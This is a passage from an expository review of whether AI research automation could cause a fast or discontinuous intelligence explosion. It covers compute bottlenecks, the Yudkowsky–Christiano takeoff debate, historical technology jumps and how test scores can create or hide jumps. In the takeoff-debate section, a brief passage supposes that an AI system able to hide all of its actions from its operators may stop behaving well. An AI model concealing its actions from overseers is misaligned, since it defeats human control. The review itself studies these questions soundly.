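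Neither estimate is reliable. The raw-calculation version has better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result. The near-frontier version has a worse problem because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio in a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

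Even the ratio for OpenAI is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite another estimate that 90% of the company's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. One ratio is 27 times the other, though the two sources may define research differently. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive.

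### Methods that pay off only at scale

Compute for training may matter as well as compute for experiments. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains that some innovations are *scale-dependent*, meaning they save a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

The main example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older type of neural network called the LSTM. In small experiments with about 10^15 calculations, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM. With 30 times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. If the trend continues up to 10^23 calculations, the advantage would be more than 20,000-fold. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for most of that gain.

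Software can seem to improve every year even if nobody discovers anything new, because companies train larger models, which makes their existing methods more valuable. In a software intelligence explosion, training compute could not keep growing, so this source of progress would stop. Estimates of the returns to research would be too high, since they count gains from larger training runs as gains from research. Davidson's argument based on the past ten years would also be weaker, since growing training runs may be why progress continued despite fewer near-frontier experiments.

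The evidence for this is thin. None of the experiments used more than 10^18 calculations, and those with LSTMs used fewer than 10^17, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates a trend over at least five orders of magnitude. Better data may also explain much of the progress. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute (not counting the compute used to train BERT). If gains from better data don't depend on scale, better data alone might make an explosion possible. AI researchers might also find new methods that work well without larger training runs, although the essay's author suspects that people would already have found such methods if they were easy to find.

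The essay also includes an argument that favors an explosion. Many estimates of the returns to research assume that software becomes three times more efficient each year, but the essay's author thinks the recent rate is about ten times. Correcting this would raise the estimated returns several-fold. Even so, the author now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, and gives about a 15% chance that software becomes 100,000 times more efficient within a year. Davidson disagrees about how strong the bottleneck is, but gives an overlapping forecast of 10% to 40% for roughly the same event.

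### Tasks that only humans can do

Most of these arguments assume that AI can already do a researcher's whole job. Tadepalli models the period before that, when AI research consists of many tasks and AI can do only some of them. The tasks are complements, so even a large amount of work on one can't fully make up for a lack of work on another.

In this model, AI progress helps research in two ways. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, not capability.

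Efficiency can't produce an explosion by itself, because the remaining human tasks limit total research output. Tadepalli's main calculation uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. If AI could do unlimited work on half of the tasks, total research output would rise only about sixfold, and if it could do so on 90% of them, the limit would be about 370-fold.

Capability can't produce an explosion by itself either. Suppose a company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computing capacity is spread over more work, so total output can't exceed that of the human staff plus 1,000 more researchers.

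Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns:

- efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort
- capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

An explosion happens only if both are above 1, and the smaller one determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run. The factor 1 − σ makes capability less of an obstacle if other tasks can partly replace those only humans can do.

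Tadepalli measured research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which grew about 2.4-fold a year, while efficiency grew about 2.5-fold. In continuous growth rates, these are 0.86 and 0.92, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR of how long a task, timed by how long a skilled human needs, an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. He also estimated, from how working time is divided between shorter and longer tasks, that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs humans. Together these figures give capability returns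 of 3.45. The 60% is uncertain because it comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours.

To allow for such uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs:

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

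An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. Slow efficiency growth was the only obstacle in 37%, slow capability growth was the only one in 7%, and both were too slow in the other 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning the other five inputs exactly would remove only 24% of it. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

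The estimated efficiency returns depend heavily on whether scale-dependent innovations are counted. Tadepalli's rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. One of them, with a weight of a sixth, counts only improvements that don't depend on scale, and it is just 0.09 a year. Using that estimate alone would put the efficiency returns at about 0.1, which would rule out an explosion. Leaving it out of the average would put them at about 1.3. But the 0.09 estimate measures the efficiency of training, whereas the model uses the efficiency of running AI researchers. Tadepalli's best evidence for that is the falling price of running models of a given ability, which suggests a rate of 1.17.

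The model leaves out compute for experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied would add to those in the table. It also leaves out two things that could make an explosion more likely. AI might become better than any human at choosing what to research, which the model treats only as greater efficiency. AI might also take over all of the research, whereas in the model humans always keep a small share.

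AI may also be much better at improving some parts of AI than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could lead to a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes only one of them cheaper. Total efficiency rises quickly at first but can at most double, because the cost of the other process remains. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs.

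### Better chips and more money

Over a longer period, the supply of compute can grow. AI can help design better chips and better ways to make them, and AI companies can spend their revenue on more chips. In the constant-elasticity function, doubling the compute doubles the ceiling on the pace of research, whatever the value of ρ.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

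Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress separately can be strong enough together. Suppose that software that is 1% better makes the next improvement in software 0.7% larger and the next improvement in chips 0.4% larger, and that chips that are 1% better make the next improvement in chips 0.7% larger and the next improvement in software 0.4% larger. Progress in software alone would slow down, since 0.7 is less than 1, and so would progress in chips alone. But if both get 1% better, the next improvement in each is 1.1% larger, so progress in both accelerates.

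In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, together with 5% automation in other fields, leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Six years is slow compared with the software explosions in the previous section, some of which were over in months.

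Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop through money already operates inside AI companies, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. But the wider economic loops are slower than the software loop, because a new chip factory takes years to build, while a company can copy a better algorithm to all its computers in a day. Shortages of electricity or capital could also restrict the growth of compute.

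### Plateaus, delays and bursts

If compute for experiments were scarce, each increase in AI labour would speed up research less than the one before, until the pace levelled off and then fell. With ρ = −0.2, there could still be an intelligence explosion for a while, since research could go ten or twenty times as fast as before. With ρ = −1, research could never go more than twice as fast.

Other limits would mostly cause delay. Experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI argues that such limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity. The standard growth equation leaves them out. It allows any number of researchers to work at the same time, so it implies that a sudden large increase in researchers could bring years of progress in minutes. Research could also be delayed by the wait for new chip factories, and it would then speed up as each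 batch of chips arrived.

Tasks that only humans can do could hold research back and then cause a burst when AI learns to do them. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks, and does them so efficiently that most of the extra work it could put into them would add little. The remaining human work limits research to about 370 times its original output. If AI then learns to do 99% of the tasks, this limit rises by another factor of 370, and research speeds up as far as the supply of AI labour allows. If AI learned the extra tasks one at a time over several years, the acceleration would be gradual. If a single new model could do them all, the pace of research could change within weeks, although AI ability would still have to rise from its existing level.

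## Whether ability jumps when a threshold is crossed

In the growth models above, ability may rise very steeply, but it passes through every level on the way. Other arguments for a sudden explosion don't rely on accelerating growth. If they are right, ability will jump when AI crosses some threshold, even if research has been steady until then.

Yudkowsky, who expected a leap, debated the economist Robin Hanson, who did not, in a series of 2008 blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Christiano made a new case for smooth progress in 2018 and debated Yudkowsky in 2021.

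### A project with a hundred steps

Steady improvement in reliability can look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose a research project has 100 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An AI system that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes only 0.6% of such projects (0.95^100). A system that is 99.9% reliable completes 90% of them. An increase of less than five percentage points in reliability per step makes the success rate about 150 times higher.

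The table shows what happens if the error rate halves every year.

| Year | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Longest project with at least even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 1 | 25 | 8% | 27 steps |
| 2 | 12.5 | 28% | 55 steps |
| 3 | 6.3 | 53% | 110 steps |
| 4 | 3.1 | 73% | 221 steps |
| 5 | 1.6 | 86% | 443 steps |
| 6 | 0.8 | 92% | 886 steps |

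If the system is tested only on 100-step projects, it will go from almost always failing to usually succeeding in four years, even though the length of project it can manage doubles regularly every year. METR's time horizon, which Tadepalli used to measure capability, is a measure of the length of project a system can manage.

The system can also be useful long before it is reliable. In year 1 it completes 8% of projects, but a company that can recognise a good result could run the same project 30 times and have a 92% chance of at least one success. If results are hard to check, most of the benefit comes later and more suddenly.

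A real jump would need something else, such as a new skill that removes many mistakes at once, and that skill would have to arrive nearly complete. If the system in year 0 learned to notice and fix 90% of its mistakes, its success rate would go from 0.6% to 61%, more than three years of progress in the table. If it first learned to fix only half of them, the rate would go to 8%.

### Chimpanzees and humans

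The best-known evidence for a threshold in intelligence comes from human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and the two species share about 95% of their genetic material. Yet only humans have developed technology beyond simple tools, and they have used it to reach the Moon. If a few changes to an ape's brain were enough to make science possible, a few changes to an AI system might have a similar effect.

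Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference lies in how they work. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size were all that mattered, humans would probably have taken much less time to evolve. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, an essay from the 2008 debate, he guessed that one improvement had led to another, as when getting better at modelling other individuals helped our ancestors to model themselves.

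Yudkowsky concludes from the fossil record that returns to intelligence did not diminish sharply on the way to humans. When the brain's methods became more efficient, brains could have shrunk and saved energy. Instead they grew, and they now use about 20% of the body's energy, so extra thinking must have stayed useful. This is a reason to expect large gains from better AI, but it isn't evidence of a jump, since a long series of small gains would leave the same record.

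Much of the human advantage may also be a one-time gain from language, which lets people build on what others have learned. Going from no shared knowledge to a little could matter far more than going from a little to a lot. AI systems learn from human writing, so they have already had much of this gain. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only a small part of the possible gain from sharing knowledge. People can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another, though AI systems might be able to, and the printing press brought large gains long after the invention of writing.

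*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a different explanation. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction in their own environment, where a talent for technology was of little use. It could therefore go millions of years without making a simple change that would have made them much better inventors. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they would make such a change as soon as they could, while their systems were still weak in other ways. General intelligence would then improve gradually from a low level.

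In 2021 Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows what is possible, even though evolution did not select for the ability to build nuclear reactors. A brain that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be able to build them, so he argued that a small addition to some designs brings a great many abilities at once.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines two assumptions behind Christiano's explanation. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and the second is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their systems. If the first is false, the transition to humans was sharp for some other reason, which might also apply to AI. Even if it is true, developers could overlook the equivalent changes in AI. For instance, the ability to learn from months of experience might add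 little to scores on tests that last a few hours, so developers might give it little attention until systems were already powerful. The essay reports only a slight shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### The last missing part

Some inventions don't work until they are complete. Yudkowsky's examples in 2021 included the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Bitcoin. The brothers' earlier prototypes were not slightly slower versions of their aeroplane, and nobody launched a digital currency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

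For AI, the last part might be an understanding of AI research. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity when an AI system could do AI theory the way human researchers do. He thought the ability to rewrite its own code would not be enough.

This argument assumes that the parts are useless without each other. Suppose a system has 20 parts. If every part is essential, the system is worth nothing until it has all 20. But if each part adds a twentieth of the value, a system with 19 parts is already 95% as good as the finished one.

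Hanson thought progress in most tools looks much more like the gradual case. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve them until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build ever better tools for thinking, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

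Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community that builds and uses the tools. If a thousand equally valuable insights make a tool ten times better, each improves it by only 0.23%.

Hanson also argued that a firm with a better design would find it hard to stay far ahead, because information leaks and rivals copy what works. Copying is easier when firms share standards and design features. He argued that this is the main reason farming and industry produced less extreme winners than the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated all others.

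Yudkowsky agreed that these factors matter, but added that it also matters how quickly a competitor's output makes that competitor more capable. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. In his 2013 report, he points out that poor countries can catch up by importing knowledge, whereas chimpanzees could not import human genes. AI companies would be more like humans and chimpanzees than like countries if they kept their methods secret and their systems were too different to share improvements. If the gains were large enough, even a seven-day lead could then become decisive.

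Leaks limit one company's lead, but they don't rule out a jump across the field. If a single discovery made AI systems a hundred times more capable and every company had it within a month, no company would dominate, but the jump would be just as large.

### Why a worse version usually comes first

Christiano argues that progress will be smooth because it is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody will build a very powerful AI system before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. That first system would transform the economy, so the world would be changing quickly before the more powerful one arrived.

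Competition makes large gaps between existing AI systems and what is possible less likely, because the larger the gap, the more money there is in filling it. Suppose a company could spend a certain sum on training a system powerful enough to take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have spent half as much on a weaker system and made enormous profits from it.

Large improvements can go unfound in a field where few people are working. Christiano accepts that early flight and computer Go progressed in leaps, but few people had invested much in either. In the 2021 exchange, he first estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero was about five years ahead of the earlier trend in Go, then raised the estimate to about ten. He expected such leaps to become much rarer as more money went into AI. The first aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered to the economy, and by then many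 firms were improving them.

Yudkowsky thought this gave investors too much credit. The path to very powerful AI might start in an unfashionable area of research, where one team could spend a billion dollars before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Weaker systems might also earn little because of regulation. For example, an AI system that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes months.

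He added that small changes in ability can cause large changes in behaviour. A system that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has a reason to behave well, but one that can hide everything may not. This difference affects whether developers can control the system.

Christiano agreed that a sudden, or "hard", takeoff would be very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds. The unused ability would have built up in the meantime. His case for smooth progress therefore depends on people using each system soon after they build it.

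### Reaching criticality

A nuclear chain reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one further neutron on average, a number physicists call k. Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor for the returns when an AI system uses its gains in intelligence to make further gains, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.999 further improvements, the process dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. He therefore expects most self-improving systems either to get stuck or to explode in intelligence, with few in between.

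But crossing the threshold doesn't make growth fast. At k = 1.001, the number of improvements in each round takes 693 rounds to double. That is less than a tenth of a second if a round takes a tenth of a millisecond, and about 58 years if a round takes a month.

In Fermi's Chicago pile, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 further fissions (k = 1.0006). About 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay, and without them k would have been less than 1. The reaction could grow only with the help of these delayed neutrons, so it doubled every two minutes. If k had been 1.0006 without them, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, software changes and rented computers take effect quickly, like the fast neutrons, while new chip factories take effect slowly, like the delayed ones. An abrupt explosion would need the fast changes alone to bring k well above 1.

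A gradual approach to the threshold would also give plenty of warning. Suppose human researchers make 100 improvements a month, and each improvement, whoever made it, enables AI to make k more. Once the pace has settled, the totals are:

| k | Improvements per month |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | grows without limit |

Research would be going ten times as fast before AI could sustain the process alone. Similarly, the neutron level in Fermi's nuclear pile settled at a higher value each time the team drew the control rod out further, until the last time, when it kept rising. Christiano made a similar argument in 2021, saying that humans and AI together would make progress twice as fast before AI took over the work.

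The warning would fail if one new model took k from 0.5 to 1.5. That would require a large jump in what AI can contribute to research, so the criticality argument implies an abrupt explosion only if something like supplying a missing part causes such a jump.

Nobody knows where the threshold is. Yudkowsky thinks Good's ultraintelligent machine is far more than an explosion requires, because evolution produced human intelligence with no foresight. In 2013, his median guess for the threshold was a system much better than the automated design programs of the time but well short of many fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann.

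### Unused computing power

A new method could improve AI very quickly if there were already enough computers to run it at scale. Yudkowsky considers a careless group with a design that is already capable of significant self-improvement. Excited by the early results, the group gives it a hundred thousand times as much computing power. Adding hardware could then start an intelligence explosion, just as adding uranium bricks can start a chain reaction. Better algorithms and extra hardware each make the other more valuable, so the combined gain could be large.

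The size of the jump depends on how much computing power is available but not already being used to improve AI. If the largest training runs normally grow fivefold each year, a method that suddenly justified a run 100 times as large would bring nearly three years of growth at once. If companies already used most of their chips for their largest runs, they would have few left to add.

The argument was stronger in 2008, when very little of the world's computing power was running AI. *Hard Takeoff* suggested that a midsize computer cluster might be enough for high-grade thinking much faster than a human's. AI companies now buy chips for AI and keep them busy. They could still move chips from serving customers to research within days, and a more efficient method would make all their chips more productive.

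Small experiments might not reveal how good a new method is, because some methods, like the Transformer, have a larger advantage in larger training runs. Developers can reduce the surprise by testing the method at several sizes. Any jump in ability would also be less abrupt if the method needed a new training run.

### How the predictions have fared

The two sides made few predictions that clearly disagreed, but one was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of being able to win a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard. Commenters disagreed about whether this met every condition of the bet, but Yudkowsky had thought such a result more likely than Christiano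 had.

Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally would now have reason to trust Yudkowsky about twice as much, although Christiano noted that neither had thought carefully about the contest. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, but he expected to change his mind less if AI won in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is roughly what happened, since AI won gold only in the last year and the model didn't solve the sixth problem.

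The medal shows that progress was faster than Christiano expected, but it isn't good evidence of a jump. Google DeepMind's systems had won the equivalent of a silver medal in 2024, one point short of gold, so a slightly weaker version preceded the one that won gold. A medal is also a threshold on a test of only six problems. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that a gold could mean very different things depending on whether the problems happened to suit AI.

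AI coding tools have improved steadily, as Christiano predicted, but much faster than he expected. In 2021 he expected mediocre coding assistants, then slightly better ones, with annual revenue starting below $10 million and doubling each year. At that rate, $10 million in 2022 would become $160 million in 2026, but AI coding tools now earn billions. Yudkowsky expected their ability to jump, but said he would have little right to be surprised by either a five-year standstill or a massive leap within two years. Their steady improvement therefore supports Christiano's view but is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's.

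Christiano was also right about investment. He expected spending on AI to grow from about $10 billion a year to hundreds of billions or even trillions before AI transformed the world, while Yudkowsky said his own model nearly ruled this out. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres. But Christiano expected competition to erode the high profit margins of the chip designer Nvidia, which instead became the world's most valuable company.

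Hanson's account of competition has held up fairly well. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, as Yudkowsky expected, but several have systems of similar ability, and nearly all use some version of the Transformer. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality. Hanson had expected AI to advance separately in each field. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, learned a wide range of tasks, which Yudkowsky regarded as evidence against that expectation.

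GPT-3 did most of those tasks badly, which fits Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzee case, because general ability appeared early, in a weak system, and then improved. In 2021 Yudkowsky called this generality shallow and expected a deeper kind to come later. Since then, language models have progressed from writing short pieces of code to doing long research tasks, with no obvious jump to the deeper kind. The comparison with chimpanzees is therefore weaker evidence for a jump than it was in 2008, though one could still happen at a higher level of ability.

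The missing-part argument was wrong about AI as a whole, because incomplete systems are useful and profitable. It is still plausible for particular skills, such as catching one's own mistakes or learning from long experience. Even one such skill could matter a great deal for research.

The threshold in the criticality argument is still real, but developers have been able to watch AI approach it. Anthropic, for example, saw the share of its research and development work that AI completes with little supervision grow very fast in 2026, though people were still closely involved in most of the work.

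## How often technologies and AI test scores have jumped

The history of other technologies gives some idea of how common jumps are. AI test scores are more direct evidence, but they can jump when ability has risen steadily, and they sometimes fail to show a real jump in ability.

### Jumps in 38 technological trends

The research group AI Impacts spent several years looking for jumps in past technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the time a message took to cross the Atlantic.

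The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of graphs with abrupt steps. They then looked for data on something each technology should have affected. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how they measured a jump in years. Suppose a quantity was rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention has just taken it to 800. At the old rate, that increase of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

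A jump counted if it was at least ten years, and as large if it was at least a hundred. It was also "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend, since a surprising point means little when the earlier data are sparse or erratic. AI Impacts (2015) gives the totals on a summary page that it updated until 2021:

| | All jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|
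| Number found | 88 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events caused the 14 large and robust jumps, because some events affected several trends. A trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any one year, but on average these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

Most jumps were in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, while six trends in how well products did their main job had two jumps in total, neither large. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. This pattern fits Christiano's argument that competition removes large gaps, since few people were competing to build the largest possible ship.

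### Atomic bombs and transatlantic flights

Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful, doubling about every 500 years. The first atomic bombs, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the old rate, those eleven further doublings would have taken more than 5,500 years. With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or over 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

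Early atomic bombs may not have brought a jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, building one more bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. But it gives no sign that atomic bombs were cheaper for the same explosive power, and with development costs included, they were about ten times as expensive as TNT.

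The jump in the power of bombs is also a poor analogy for an AI system that reaches criticality. AI Impacts attributes the jump mainly to the huge difference between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky compares AI to the start of a chain reaction in a nuclear pile, not to the power of bombs.

Bombs kept improving quickly after the jump. By 1960 the best were 5 million times as powerful as TNT, which is ten more doublings in 15 years. Progress changed speed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. If the same is true of AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress after it than before.

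The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner, a jump equal to about 350 years of progress at the previous rate. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, a speed that liners averaged by 1909, but it couldn't fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record, and all of that progress showed up in the record at once when their range was long enough.

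Someone who had followed the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted this. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles, whose speed and range had also been increasing before they first crossed an ocean.

### What the record implies for AI

Nearly a third of the trends had a large and robust jump, but this is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends where they suspected a jump. Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The neural network AlexNet, famous for its success at recognising images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend.

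This is weak evidence about whether AI could jump, because ten years of progress is an extremely high threshold in such a fast-moving field. METR's time horizon has recently doubled every 131 days. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be 28 doublings and would multiply the horizon by about 250 million, for example from one hour to 28,000 years. A one-year jump would multiply it by seven, which could matter enormously for AI research but would be far too small to count in the historical study.

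### How a measure can create or hide a jump

Measuring a jump requires a scale, and AI ability has no natural one. Ord uses chess ratings to illustrate the problem. These ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, and each gain of about 120 points doubles a player's odds of beating a given opponent. The table shows a program that gains 120 points a year and plays against an opponent rated 2,000 (ignoring draws).

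| Year | Rating | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,520 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 2 | 1,760 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 2,240 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 | 2,480 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The same program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of winning rise exponentially, and its share of games won rises faster and faster before levelling off.

Now suppose the program goes from 2,000 to 2,480 in a single step after year 4. This is four years of progress on the rating scale, and also on the odds scale if we recognise that the odds were growing exponentially. But if we draw a straight line through the odds in years 0 and 4, the same step looks like 64 years of progress. Converting jumps into years therefore makes the choice of scale irrelevant only if we get the shape of the earlier trend right.

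Whether ship size appears to have jumped depends on the trend it is compared with. One measure of British warship size jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876 relative to a linear or exponential trend, but never by more than ten years relative to a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola. Similarly, if an intelligence explosion accelerated smoothly, someone who expected steady exponential growth could keep seeing jumps.

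A measure can even go to infinity when nothing extraordinary has happened. Ord's example is the time between failures, a standard measure of reliability in engineering. If a system's error rate falls from 4% to 3%, 2%, 1% and then 0%, the average number of tasks per failure rises from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. But the system's reliability has only risen from 96% to 100%, in equal steps, and it may still be unable to do many harder tasks.

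### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known debate about jumps in test scores began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability "emergent" if small models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and then improved sharply. Such jumps suggested that a slightly larger model might suddenly acquire a dangerous skill.

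In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. For the same reason, success on a 100-step project looks sudden. When they gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition models by scoring those models more harshly.

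A jump can still matter even if a score that gives partial credit rises smoothly, because someone who needs the right number can't use an answer with only four of its five digits correct. The smooth measure is also easier to find once people know which ability to look for.

More recent work suggests that some jumps are real, even though scoring can make gradual progress look sudden. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models of several sizes, repeating the training at each size from many random starting points. On some tasks, most models either learned the skill well or failed at it. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with model size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a genuine jump in ability.

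In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) extended Schaeffer's argument to test scores in general. If a model's errors fall steadily as its training compute multiplies, its score on a fixed test follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. The score then levels off near 100%, even if the model is still improving. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point but removes nine-tenths of the errors.

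They conclude that the right measure depends on what people need. An engineer who checks an AI system's code every few hours cares about its success rate on tasks of that length, which can't rise above 100%. An engineer who wants to hand over ever longer projects cares about how long a project the system can complete, which has no upper limit. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant measure would be how much a system speeds up AI research, which most tests don't measure.

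### METR's time horizon

The time horizon has no fixed maximum, unlike the score on an ordinary test. METR has an AI system attempt each of its software tasks several times, then fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon isn't how long a system can work on its own, and doesn't mean that the system has a 50% chance of completing every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

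Ord compares the time horizon to the time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks there is a good argument that an AI system as general as a human would have an infinite horizon. The horizon would then have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. If so, an accelerating horizon wouldn't by itself prove that AI ability was accelerating, since a steady fall in errors could have the same effect.

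The horizon can also jump because of the tasks that happen to be in the test. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so a system that becomes good enough for the shorter ones can soon do the longer ones too. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability from the results on all tasks, without converting it into time, progress looked almost identical to METR's original trend.

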